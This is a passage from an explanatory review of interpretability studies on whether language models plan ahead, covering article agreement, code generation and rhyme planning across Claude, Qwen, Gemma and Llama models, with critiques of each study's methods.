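Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied what activates neurons of this kind in GPT-2 and Pythia. They found that some attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, respond to particular contexts. One head helped activate a neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as", but not in "such as".

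A head that responds to context could be contributing to planning or just matching surface patterns. The apple prompt can't distinguish between these because it already contains the noun. A better test needs a prompt that describes the noun without naming it, and a way to find the network's representation of that noun.

### From neurons to features

Single neurons are usually hard to match to a particular noun, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the language model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) using units that are easier to interpret. The MLP processes each position separately after attention has brought in information from earlier positions.

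If $h$ is the input to the MLP, the transcoder computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is its estimate of the MLP's output and $f$ sets negative values to zero. Each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the MLP's real output while keeping most activations at or near zero. The transcoders for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features per layer, so each feature can specialise in one concept.

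To label a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly and list the tokens whose scores it raises. A feature that responds to passages about accountants and raises tokens such as "acc" probably represents accountants. To switch it off, they set its activation to zero, giving a new list $z'$, and add

$$\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

to the output of the real MLP. This removes the feature's contribution and leaves the rest of the MLP's output alone, including anything the transcoder failed to capture.

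### From features to a circuit

A feature circuit is a diagram of how features affect one another on a particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method for making these diagrams in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The first step is to replace the model's MLPs with transcoders and add a correction for their errors, so that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

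The method then fixes the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, at the values they had on the prompt. It also fixes the factors that rescale the hidden states. With these held constant, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features and tokens. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

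where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If an "accountant" feature has an activation of 6 and its connection to a feature that promotes "an" has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 3.

The researchers calculate these contributions backwards from the token the model predicted to the words of the prompt. They discard the weakest contributions and group similar features. Hanna and Ameisen did this for Qwen-3, using simpler transcoders than Anthropic's and an open software library from *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). In Hanna and Ameisen's circuit for the sentence about financial records, "accountant" features at the word "is" activate features that raise the probability of "an".

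The circuit is still a hypothesis about the original model because, as Ameisen and colleagues warn, the substitute may reach the same output by a different mechanism. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a circuit can show what information reached "is" but not why attention moved it there. Researchers therefore test a circuit by changing features in the original model. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, the results generally agreed with the circuits, with some deviations.

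### Three tests of agreement

Hanna and Ameisen built three sets of sentences in which a small word has to agree with a later one:

| Task | What an example prompt describes | Word to choose | Later word it must suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | The job of handling financial records | "an" | "accountant" |
| is/are | Five dogs, four of which leave | "is" | "1" |
| el/la | A sea animal with eight tentacles (in Spanish) | "el" | "pulpo" (octopus) |

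In the Spanish task, the article has to match the gender of the noun. The three sets contain 458, 360 and 411 examples. In the English article task, the correct answer is "a" in 353 examples and "an" in only 105, so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore measured recall separately for each word. Recall of "an" is the share of sentences requiring "an" in which the model predicts it.

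| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | Zero (always "a") | Very low |
| 4 billion | Intermediate | Just below one half |
| 8 billion | Intermediate, higher than at 4 billion | Perfect |
| 14 billion | Above 0.8 | Perfect |

All the models had recall above 0.8 for "a". On the Spanish task, recall of "la", the less common article in the set, rose with model size but never passed 0.6.

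These models had received further training to follow instructions. The base versions, which are closer to GPT-3, did slightly better on "a/an" but much worse on "is". Further training therefore can't explain the success with "an", but it may explain the success with "is", since that task involves arithmetic, which developers emphasise in later training.

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number almost every time, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The researchers conclude that these models could subtract, and that they made mistakes with "is" because they failed to plan the verb. However, the models produced the number a forward pass later than the verb, so they may not have finished the subtraction when they had to choose between "is" and "are". Gwern's orangutan test of GPT-3 had the same weakness.

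The 14-billion-parameter model did the opposite. Given "is" where the answer was more than one, it tended to write "1", which agreed with the verb but was the wrong answer. Its choice of number depended on the verb already in the text, so if it wrote the wrong verb, it could then give the wrong number.

### Switching the noun off and on

To test the circuits, Hanna and Ameisen wrote a program to pick out the features that represented the expected noun. Each feature had to be active at "is". It also had to either raise the score of the noun or its first few letters, or have the noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly. Because the job description doesn't contain the noun, such a feature can't merely record a word from the prompt.

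They set these features to zero in sentences that a model had completed correctly, and the probability of "an" fell in sentences that needed it. They also multiplied the features' activations by five in sentences that a model had got wrong, which raised the probability of "an" sharply. This worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters as well as the largest. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help, so a general disturbance at "is" doesn't explain the improvement.

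Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". Hanna and Ameisen explain that the models already default to "a", so the noun matters most when the right article is "an". Suppose, for example, that a model gives "an" a probability of 0.10 when it has no information about the noun, and that a noun feature shifts the log-odds by 4.4 towards the right article. An "accountant" feature would raise the probability of "an" from 0.10 to 0.90, while an equally strong "bookkeeper" feature would raise that of "a" only from 0.90 to 0.999. Switching off the feature would therefore lower the probability of the right article by 0.80 for "accountant" but only by about 0.10 for "bookkeeper".

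A small effect on "a" therefore does not rule out a real contribution from the noun. But the circuits suggest that this contribution was also smaller than for "an". In sentences that needed "an", more of the influence on the prediction passed through noun features when the model was right than when it was wrong. For "a" this pattern was weaker and reversed, so the models probably relied mostly on the default.

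The mid-sized models seem to have part of the same mechanism. Many noun features were active when they correctly chose "an", but far fewer were active when they failed to. The two smallest models had few active noun features whether or not they chose correctly, and the largest had many. This helps explain why multiplying the features corrected the mid-sized models' errors. These models had a connection from the noun to "an", but they often represented the noun too weakly for the connection to take effect.

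### Other explanations of "an"

An "accountant" feature might make "an" more likely without any backward planning. Its output could happen to point in nearly the same direction as the vector for "an", while another part of the network makes both "a" and "an" more likely because the grammar requires an article. Together, these effects would favour "an" without any intermediate step that determines which article fits the noun.

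Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features again while freezing all the other features at their original values, so that the noun features could affect the output only directly. Switching them off hurt the prediction much less than before, and multiplying them by five hurt it about as often as it helped. Much of the noun features' effect must therefore pass through later features, including those that promote one article or the other.

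Another experiment supports this. When the researchers activated the same noun features in the middle of simple children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" directly before it, so the features evidently don't make an article more likely in every context. The experiment also shows that the features can cause the noun itself, which forward planning requires, whereas the article test measured only the probability of the article.

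The frozen-feature test doesn't exclude every kind of learned association, since the network learned the link from "accountant" to "an" from text. This link differs from surface pattern matching because it depends on a representation of a word the model hasn't written yet, and the same representation later helps to produce that word.

Another objection is that the network treats "an accountant" as one long word spread over several tokens. Choosing "an" would then be like writing the first syllable of a word, which would not count as planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the "is/are" task gives similar results, although "is 1 dog" is a much less plausible unit. Switching off features for the number 1 made "is" less likely, and multiplying them made it more likely. This is persuasive for "is", but some familiar article-noun pairs could still work as units. Even then, the network would have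 identified the noun before writing the article, so the objection counts more against backward planning than against forward planning.

Results in other languages were mixed. On the Spanish task, the researchers found few noun features, some of which responded to the English word for the noun, and changing them had little effect. Qwen-3's weaker Spanish may explain this. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, like "head" in "ten head of cattle". The researchers took ten Chinese sentences and replaced the noun features in each with those from another. The measure word changed to the expected one in about 20% of cases for the smallest model and 52% at best. When they froze later features, the effect roughly halved. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so the noun may directly raise their probability.

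### Steering the answer to a question

Hanna and Ameisen's evidence comes from one family of models, and their method needs a transcoder for every layer. Maar and colleagues used a simpler intervention on 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote questions whose answers were common nouns and paired nouns that take different articles ("a" or "an"), such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale".

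For each noun, they averaged the hidden states from 13 questions that strongly suggested it. To steer from noun 1 to noun 2, they added the vector

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1)$$

to one hidden state in a new question, where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the two averages. They tried the last word of the question, the question mark and the line break after it, and used whichever position and layer worked best. This was usually the last word. The question mark worked best for the Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which either noun in the pair could answer.

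Steering made both the new noun and the article that fits it more common in all 23 models. For example, steering from "eye" towards "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common, before the model wrote any noun. But when a question strongly suggested the original noun, steered models produced the new noun much less often than when a question asked for it directly. Maar and colleagues suggest that information about the answer is spread over several positions and layers, so changing one hidden state leaves much of it in place.

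The experiment covers many more models than Hanna and Ameisen's, but provides less evidence about how the article depends on the noun. The steering vector contains every average difference between the two sets of questions. If a model separately represents that the next answer needs "an", the vector will include that too, and could change the article directly rather than through the noun. Estimating the vectors from prompts that asked for nouns without articles would have reduced this problem.

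A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B used prompts like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost", followed by a question about how many remained and an answer beginning "Now there". When the right answer was 1 and the researchers steered towards 3, the model wrote "are" in 53% of cases but never wrote "3". The steering vector seems to have changed the verb without changing the planned number.

Steering from 3 to 1 gave better evidence of planning, though it changed the verb in only 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. The prompt about keys was an exception, with "is" in 93% of answers and "1" in 58%. The new verb alone can't explain the new number, because the model never wrote "1" when the researchers just added "is" to the prompt. So in a few cases, steering probably changed a representation of the answer that affected both words.

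### Planning and improvising in code

Code offers a different kind of test, because an early bracket or variable name can commit a program to a particular method. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, on short Python problems. They used features from sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but break down an MLP's output instead of predicting it from the input.

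The researchers required a planning feature to meet two criteria. First, it must encode a future token, meaning the token is among those the feature's output direction raises most. Second, it must influence what the model writes before that token. Suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the planned one, and remove the planned token from the output. If a feature encodes a token but matters only just before the model writes it, the researchers call this improvising.

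They set aside cases where the planned token was already in the prompt, since the feature might reflect the prompt rather than a plan, and cases where suppression produced nonsense. In one problem, suppressing features for the Python keyword "for" changed the program in the required way, but they labelled the case "can't say" because "for" was also an ordinary word in the instructions.

One problem asked the model to sort a list of school subjects and marks by mark. The model's solution sorted by item 1 of each pair, which in Python is the second item. When the model was about to write the comma after the list's name, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would come several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests. This looks like backward planning, because the comma is useful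 only if a sorting rule follows.

Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to calculate the $n$th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with $n$ layers, and correctly used the formula

$$T(n) = \frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}.$$

Suppressing features for the "2" in $n+2$ made the model switch from the formula to an incorrect method. But Nainani and colleagues traced the plan back to the word "find" near the start of the prompt, before any mention of tetrahedral numbers. A hidden state can't depend on later words, so the feature at "find" can't have encoded a plan for this formula, and suppressing it must have disturbed something more general. Features at later positions might still have encoded such a plan.

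A feature might therefore meet the criteria without representing a plan. If suppressing it makes the model write a different program, the next token, the intermediate tokens and the supposed target may all change together. The researchers also tried a range of strengths for each group of features, which gave them more chances to find such a change. Suppressing random features at the same strengths would show how often this happens by chance.

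Of 60 problems that the instruction-trained model solved, the researchers classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvising. They couldn't confidently classify the other 36, so the results don't show how often the model plans. The base model solved all 11 improvising problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. The planning problems may have been harder, since the researchers chose all 24 from problems that the instruction-trained model could solve.

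The base model still showed signs of planning. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training helps a model select among plans it can already form. If so, next-token training can produce planning features, though a few worked examples from one small model give only limited support for a general claim.

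The researchers also gave the instruction-trained model the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but they found no feature that met both criteria for planning the rhyme. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. There, features for the word's sound combined with features for compulsion, which the phrase "had to grab" had activated. The search covered only features in MLP outputs, so it could have missed a plan that attention carried from the end of the first line.

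## Intervening on a planned rhyme

The carrot couplet that Nainani and colleagues gave to Gemma-2-2B was already well known. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, and concluded in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Haiku planned the rhyme. Outside researchers can't examine Haiku's hidden states, so they have looked for the same behaviour in open models. Some report planning in every model they tried, and others report very little.

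### The rabbit at the line break

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it might choose "rabbit" first and write the line to end with that word.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers set out to show that Haiku didn't plan ahead. They expected to find two separate paths to the last word, one promoting words that rhyme with "grab it" and the other promoting words that make sense.

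Researchers traced the influences on "rabbit" backwards through Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Features at the word "it" activate features for words with a similar ending. These activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, before Haiku has written any of the second line. At the end of the second line, the candidate features help activate other features that raise the probability of "rabbit".

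To test this, the researchers changed the features at the line break in Haiku. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they instead added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, Haiku wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

When tried at each token in turn, the "green" intervention had an effect only at the line break. This counts against a simpler explanation, that the feature makes Haiku write "green" wherever it is added. If that were so, adding it just before the last word should work at least as well as adding it a line earlier.

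Haiku's choice of "like" is the best evidence of backward planning. The "rabbit" features at the line break activate features for comparisons, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" replaced these words with ones that suited "habit". The word "like" comes three words before "rabbit", so choosing it involves planning further ahead than choosing between "a" and "an".

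Lindsey and colleagues then added a "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Haiku's second line was originally about a peaceful night, but with the "rabbit" feature added, it described the moon lighting "the path of a lone white rabbit". One line listed as a success ends in "hare", so the researchers may have counted close matches.

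The 70% measures how often Haiku follows a plan it is given, not how often it makes one. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the transcoder missed some features. They also warn that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. The suppression of "rabbit" is better evidence of what Haiku does by itself, because it removes something Haiku had produced unaided. However, the detailed account of that experiment covers only one couplet.

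### A mouse in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic repeated the experiment on a newer model in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers look for recurring themes.

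The researchers applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 with the same first line. The description of the hidden state at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and converted the original and edited versions back into hidden states. They added the difference between the two to Opus's hidden state at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

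The change worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. One ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that a different layer may matter more than the one they changed.

The result supports forward planning but reveals little about backward planning. In the example given, the new line is "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", which keeps the first five words of the original, and those words suit a mouse as well as a rabbit. Opus's original line was also identical to the one from Haiku that Anthropic had published a year earlier, so Opus may have memorized it rather than composed it.

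### Steering between rhyme families

Maar and colleagues ran their steering experiment on couplets as well as questions, with the same 23 open models. For the couplets, they steered towards a family of rhymes, such as "-ight" words like "light" and "night", instead of a single word.

The researchers chose ten rhyme families and 20 pairs of families to steer between. For each family, another language model wrote 105 first lines. The researchers used 85 of these to calculate the average hidden state at the end of the line and kept 20 for testing. They then steered from one family to another, such as from "-ing" to "-ight", at either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For each test line, they sampled 50 versions of the second line.

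Steering at the last word worked in every model. Steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines rhymed correctly, except in two of the base models that rhymed worst. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

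To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of each second line and asked the model to supply a new one without seeing the first line. The model then had no reason to rhyme, so if it still tended to choose a word from the original rhyme family, the rest of the line must have been leading towards that family. For example, a line that ends "enduring every" might lead to "trick" even when the model can't see the "brick" it originally rhymed with.

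In all 23 models, the new word came from the original family more often than expected by chance. When the researchers steered a model towards another family, its lines led to that family about as often as unsteered lines led to their own. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Base models rhymed less well than models with further training but also passed the test, which suggests that next-token training is enough to produce whatever the test measures.

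However, a model could pass without planning most of the line. Suppose it writes five words without preparing a rhyme, then attends to the earlier word "light" and finishes with "in the night". Given only the line up to "in the", it will often produce "night" again. The test gives the same result whether the model began preparing the rhyme at the first word of the line or two words before the end.

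The subject of the poem could also lead the model to a rhyming word. A first line ending in "light" is often about the sky or the time of day, and a second line on the same subject may lead to "night". Steering doesn't remove this problem, because words such as "light", "bright" and "night" are related in meaning as well as sound, so the average difference between two rhyme families may include a difference in subject. The researchers could check this by repeating the test with a request for a second line that doesn't rhyme.

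Maar and colleagues measured how soon steering changed the model's predictions. In one example from Gemma3 27B, the second line began with "Now" with or without steering, but steering changed the most likely next word from "it" to "all". A change this early suggests that steering affected more than the last few words, though it doesn't show that "all" made the new rhyme easier to reach.

### Two attention heads

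The researchers identified much of the mechanism in Gemma2 9B that carries the rhyme into the second line. They steered at the line break and looked for points where the steered and unsteered lines began to differ. For example, after "And stood for years, enduring", the unsteered model favoured "every trick", while the steered model favoured "sun and rain".

The researchers then ran the model without steering but replaced the outputs of two attention heads with those from a steered run. This recovered between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the two continuations. The range comes from only four couplets, which they had picked because steering changed the middle of the second line.

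Throughout the second line, the two heads attend to the last word of the first line and the line break after it. But they contribute much to the prediction only at certain points, usually near the end of the line. Gemma2 9B therefore seems to look up the rhyme only a few words before producing it.

Steering at the line break had a strong effect in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, but not in the other sizes and families. Maar and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, where a rhyme is due, but not after the second. The corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at line breaks, which fits with the failure of steering there.

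Steering towards one word worked less well than steering towards a family of rhymes. Steering the models towards ending a line with "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. These models may represent the sound they need before they choose a word, whereas Haiku had already represented "rabbit" and "habit".

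### Qwen-3 looks back

Hanna and Ameisen searched for a longer plan in Qwen-3 and mostly didn't find one. They had Qwen-3 32B write first lines of couplets on 43 topics, kept 985 after filtering, and had models of different sizes write the second lines. The model with 14 billion parameters rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting words that shared only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

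They traced the circuits behind successful rhymes, as they had with "an accountant". In one couplet, the first line ends in "stayed" and Qwen-3 14B ends the second with "where the shadows laid". The model shows little sign of a plan when it begins the second line. About halfway through, features that indicate the line is nearing its end become active. They cause the model to attend to the end of the first line, where other features represent the sound of "stayed". Information about that sound then passes into the second line and leads the model to write "laid".

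The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they strengthened the "near the end of a line" features at the beginning of the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. Sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers reversed these features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

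Hanna and Ameisen next weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The larger models followed the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fair success rate given that they rhyme only 60% of the time without intervention. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning.

The intervention also changed the earlier words in the second line. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, it did so sooner than random sampling would have. To test whether the new words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme equally often after either line, so the steered line didn't fit the new rhyme any better.

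This test could miss some backward planning. Steering stayed on while the model chose the last word, and it may have been strong enough to produce the new rhyme after almost any line. When the researchers turned steering off, the steered lines led to the original rhyme about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original lines. A difference in this direction would be expected if the model planned backward, but the researchers had selected couplets whose original line ended in a rhyme, which guaranteed the higher figure. Their conclusion that Qwen-3 shows no strong backward planning is fair, but the experiment doesn't rule out a weak form.

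A few of the larger models' circuits contained signs of a plan for a specific word. In a couplet ending "in the night", for example, a feature promoting "night" was active before the model reached that word. To test whether such features could shape the words leading up to the planned one, the researchers strengthened them while Qwen-3 continued fragments of children's stories. They checked whether each continuation contained the planned word, made sense up to that word and included a phrase that prepared for it.

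Sometimes the model met all three conditions. For example, a story in which a girl saw a cat and started to follow it became one in which she "saw a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" could produce "a recurring dream". The success rate rose with model size, but even Qwen-3 14B met all three conditions in only about 10% of cases. These plans also cover very short distances, and "in the night" is so common that the model may have learned it as a unit.

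### Copying the rhyme to the line break

Ma and Rui asked where models store information about the coming rhyme, and whether that information moves. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

To test how far ahead probes could predict ordinary text, they first had three models continue passages from a large collection of documents and trained probes to predict the tokens that followed. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. For the eighth token ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token was.

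Probes at the line break of a couplet predicted the rhyming word better than probes at the first few tokens of the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme. The models evidently gather information about the rhyme at the line break in particular. The line-break probes also did far better than probes predicting a word eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which is about how far the rhyme is from the line break on average. This second comparison is a little unfair, because the first line of a couplet rules out most possible rhymes, while ordinary text is much less constrained.

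This pattern was stronger in larger models. In Gemma-3, the line-break probe was more accurate than a probe at the next token by 0.11 in the smallest model and 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the difference was clear only in the larger models.

To find out whether the models used the information, Ma and Rui turned to activation patching. For example, they took a line ending in "fright" and gave it a hidden state from the same line ending in "fear". These are some of the results when they replaced the states at every layer:

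| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word's states | New rhyme after replacing the line break's states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In that model, changing the last word's state worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as changing the line break's state began to work. The effect at the line break peaked at layer 33, where replacing that layer's state alone produced the new rhyme in 63% of cases (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because it is based on only five pairs of couplets, with rates from 40% to 90%.

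They then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Changing any single head had no measurable effect. But when they changed five heads together, passing on only what those heads had read from the last word, the model produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. That is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect. Adding more heads lowered the rate, to 32% with 15 heads.

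These five heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break, while the two in Gemma2 9B carry it from the end of the first line into the second. The studies describe different models, but together they suggest that a model can pass the rhyme forward in stages, as Haiku may also do.

Ma and Rui checked the three largest models with steering vectors and found the same pattern. They measured only whether the rhyme changed, not whether the words before it also changed to fit the new rhyme. The prompts they list already include the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", which leaves less of the line to plan. Their result shows where Gemma-3-27B gets the rhyme from, but not that it has chosen a final word.

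### Small models at the line break

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku result in open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models had to write the last line of a four-line poem. At the line break before it, Jacopin strengthened a feature for a word with a different rhyme.

The intervention strongly affected the start of the line but not its rhyme. With a feature for "around" added, Gemma 2 2B began the line with "around" in 703 of 720 attempts. It didn't use the new rhyme any more often, once Jacopin excluded lines that merely contained the added word. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme.

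This may be partly because of how Jacopin chose the features. Jacopin looked for features that directly raise the probability of a word, which are likely to affect the next token. Lindsey and colleagues had instead traced backwards from the rhyme to find features that influenced it from a distance. Jacopin's method could therefore miss a plan that a model does have.

Jacopin therefore ran another test that didn't depend on features. Two poems were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. Jacopin replaced Gemma 2 2B's hidden states at the line break, at every layer, with those from the other poem. The model then produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that was not statistically significant. The hidden states at the line break differed between the poems, so they contained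 some information about the third line's last word, but the model barely used it to choose the rhyme.

This agrees with what Ma and Rui found in the smaller Gemma-3 models. In both experiments, however, the model could still read the last word itself. A failed intervention at the line break therefore shows that the model doesn't depend on that position for the rhyme, but it doesn't rule out a plan. Jacopin describes the result as a limit on where the Haiku finding applies, not a refutation of it.

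### Why the studies disagree

The experiments themselves contradict one another much less than their conclusions do:

| Study | Models | Where changing the rhyme worked | Did the earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes, in the examples they give |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Last word in all; line break in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Yes, more than chance would predict |
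| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | End of the first line, in the larger models | Little sign of it |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Last word in most; line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Open models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | Not at the line break | Not tested directly |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies emphasised different positions. Maar and colleagues call planning universal because they could steer every model at the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui could also change the rhyme there in most of their models, but they claim a shift in planning only for the line break. Both studies tested Gemma-3-27B and found that the line break mattered. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

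Steering at the last word is much weaker evidence of planning than steering at the line break. In the earliest layers, the hidden state at "fright" mostly represents that word, so replacing it with the state for "fear" is almost the same as editing the poem. Any model that can rhyme should then rhyme with "fear", even if it chooses the rhyme at the last moment. At the line break, the hidden state contains information about the rhyme only if the model has put it there.

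The studies also differed in what they changed. In Haiku, the researchers added or removed a particular word, such as "rabbit", while most of the open-model experiments changed only a rhyme sound. A model may represent that a line must end in "-ight" without representing whether the last word will be "knight" or "light". It can't choose words that lead to "knight" until it represents "knight" as at least a likely ending.

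Finally, the studies set different standards for backward planning. Maar and colleagues asked whether a line still led to its rhyme after they removed the first line, and even a short phrase such as "in the" could pass. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether the steered line suited the new rhyme better than the original line did, while still steering the model towards that rhyme. Because the first test can detect preparation that begins very late and the second can miss weak preparation, Qwen-3 could pass the first and fail the second without contradiction.

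The claim that planning is universal from 1 billion parameters is true only in a weak sense. Even small models use the end of the first line to choose a rhyme, and the last few words of the second line usually suit it. There is much less evidence that small models choose a particular ending before they start the second line. Size probably explains part of the difference from Haiku, but it can't explain all of it, since Gemma-3-27B used the line break and the larger Llama-3.1-70B made almost no use of it.

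### Does looking back count as planning?

Qwen-3 stores the sound of "stayed" at the end of the first line, then retrieves it when generating the rhyme. Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. Hanna and Ameisen call it forward planning because a representation in the first line causes a word at the end of the second.

By that standard, though, much ordinary text would involve planning. When a model closes a bracket, it has to look back at whether the opening one was round or square. The opening bracket causes the closing one many tokens later, but few people would say the model had planned the closing bracket. Similarly, the model represented "stayed" because it had just read the word, and would have done so even if no rhyme were due, so looking back at the word is closer to remembering a rule than to planning.

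Retrieving the rhyme sound counts as planning if it happens early enough to affect the words that lead up to the rhyme. Qwen-3 has planned two words ahead if it retrieves the sound, selects "night" and writes "in the" as a result, but it has improvised if it writes "in the" for some other reason and only then selects a rhyme.

The model could plan its rhyme without storing the plan at the line break. At each word of the second line, it could work out afresh from "grab it" that "rabbit" would make a good ending, and choose the next word accordingly. Replacing the hidden state at the line break would then do very little, even though "rabbit" would still be the reason the model wrote "like a". Where a plan is stored is therefore a poor test of whether a model plans, though it can show how the model does it.

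An experiment on when the model looks back at the first line would be more informative. Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma3 27B from attending to both the last word of the first line and the line break, and it could no longer rhyme well. It still rhymed when they blocked only one of the two, so it can get the rhyme from either position. They kept each block in place for the whole second line. If researchers blocked both positions only during the first half of that line, the model could still look up the rhyme near the end. If its rhymes then became less frequent or more forced, the model must normally use the early words to prepare for the rhyme.
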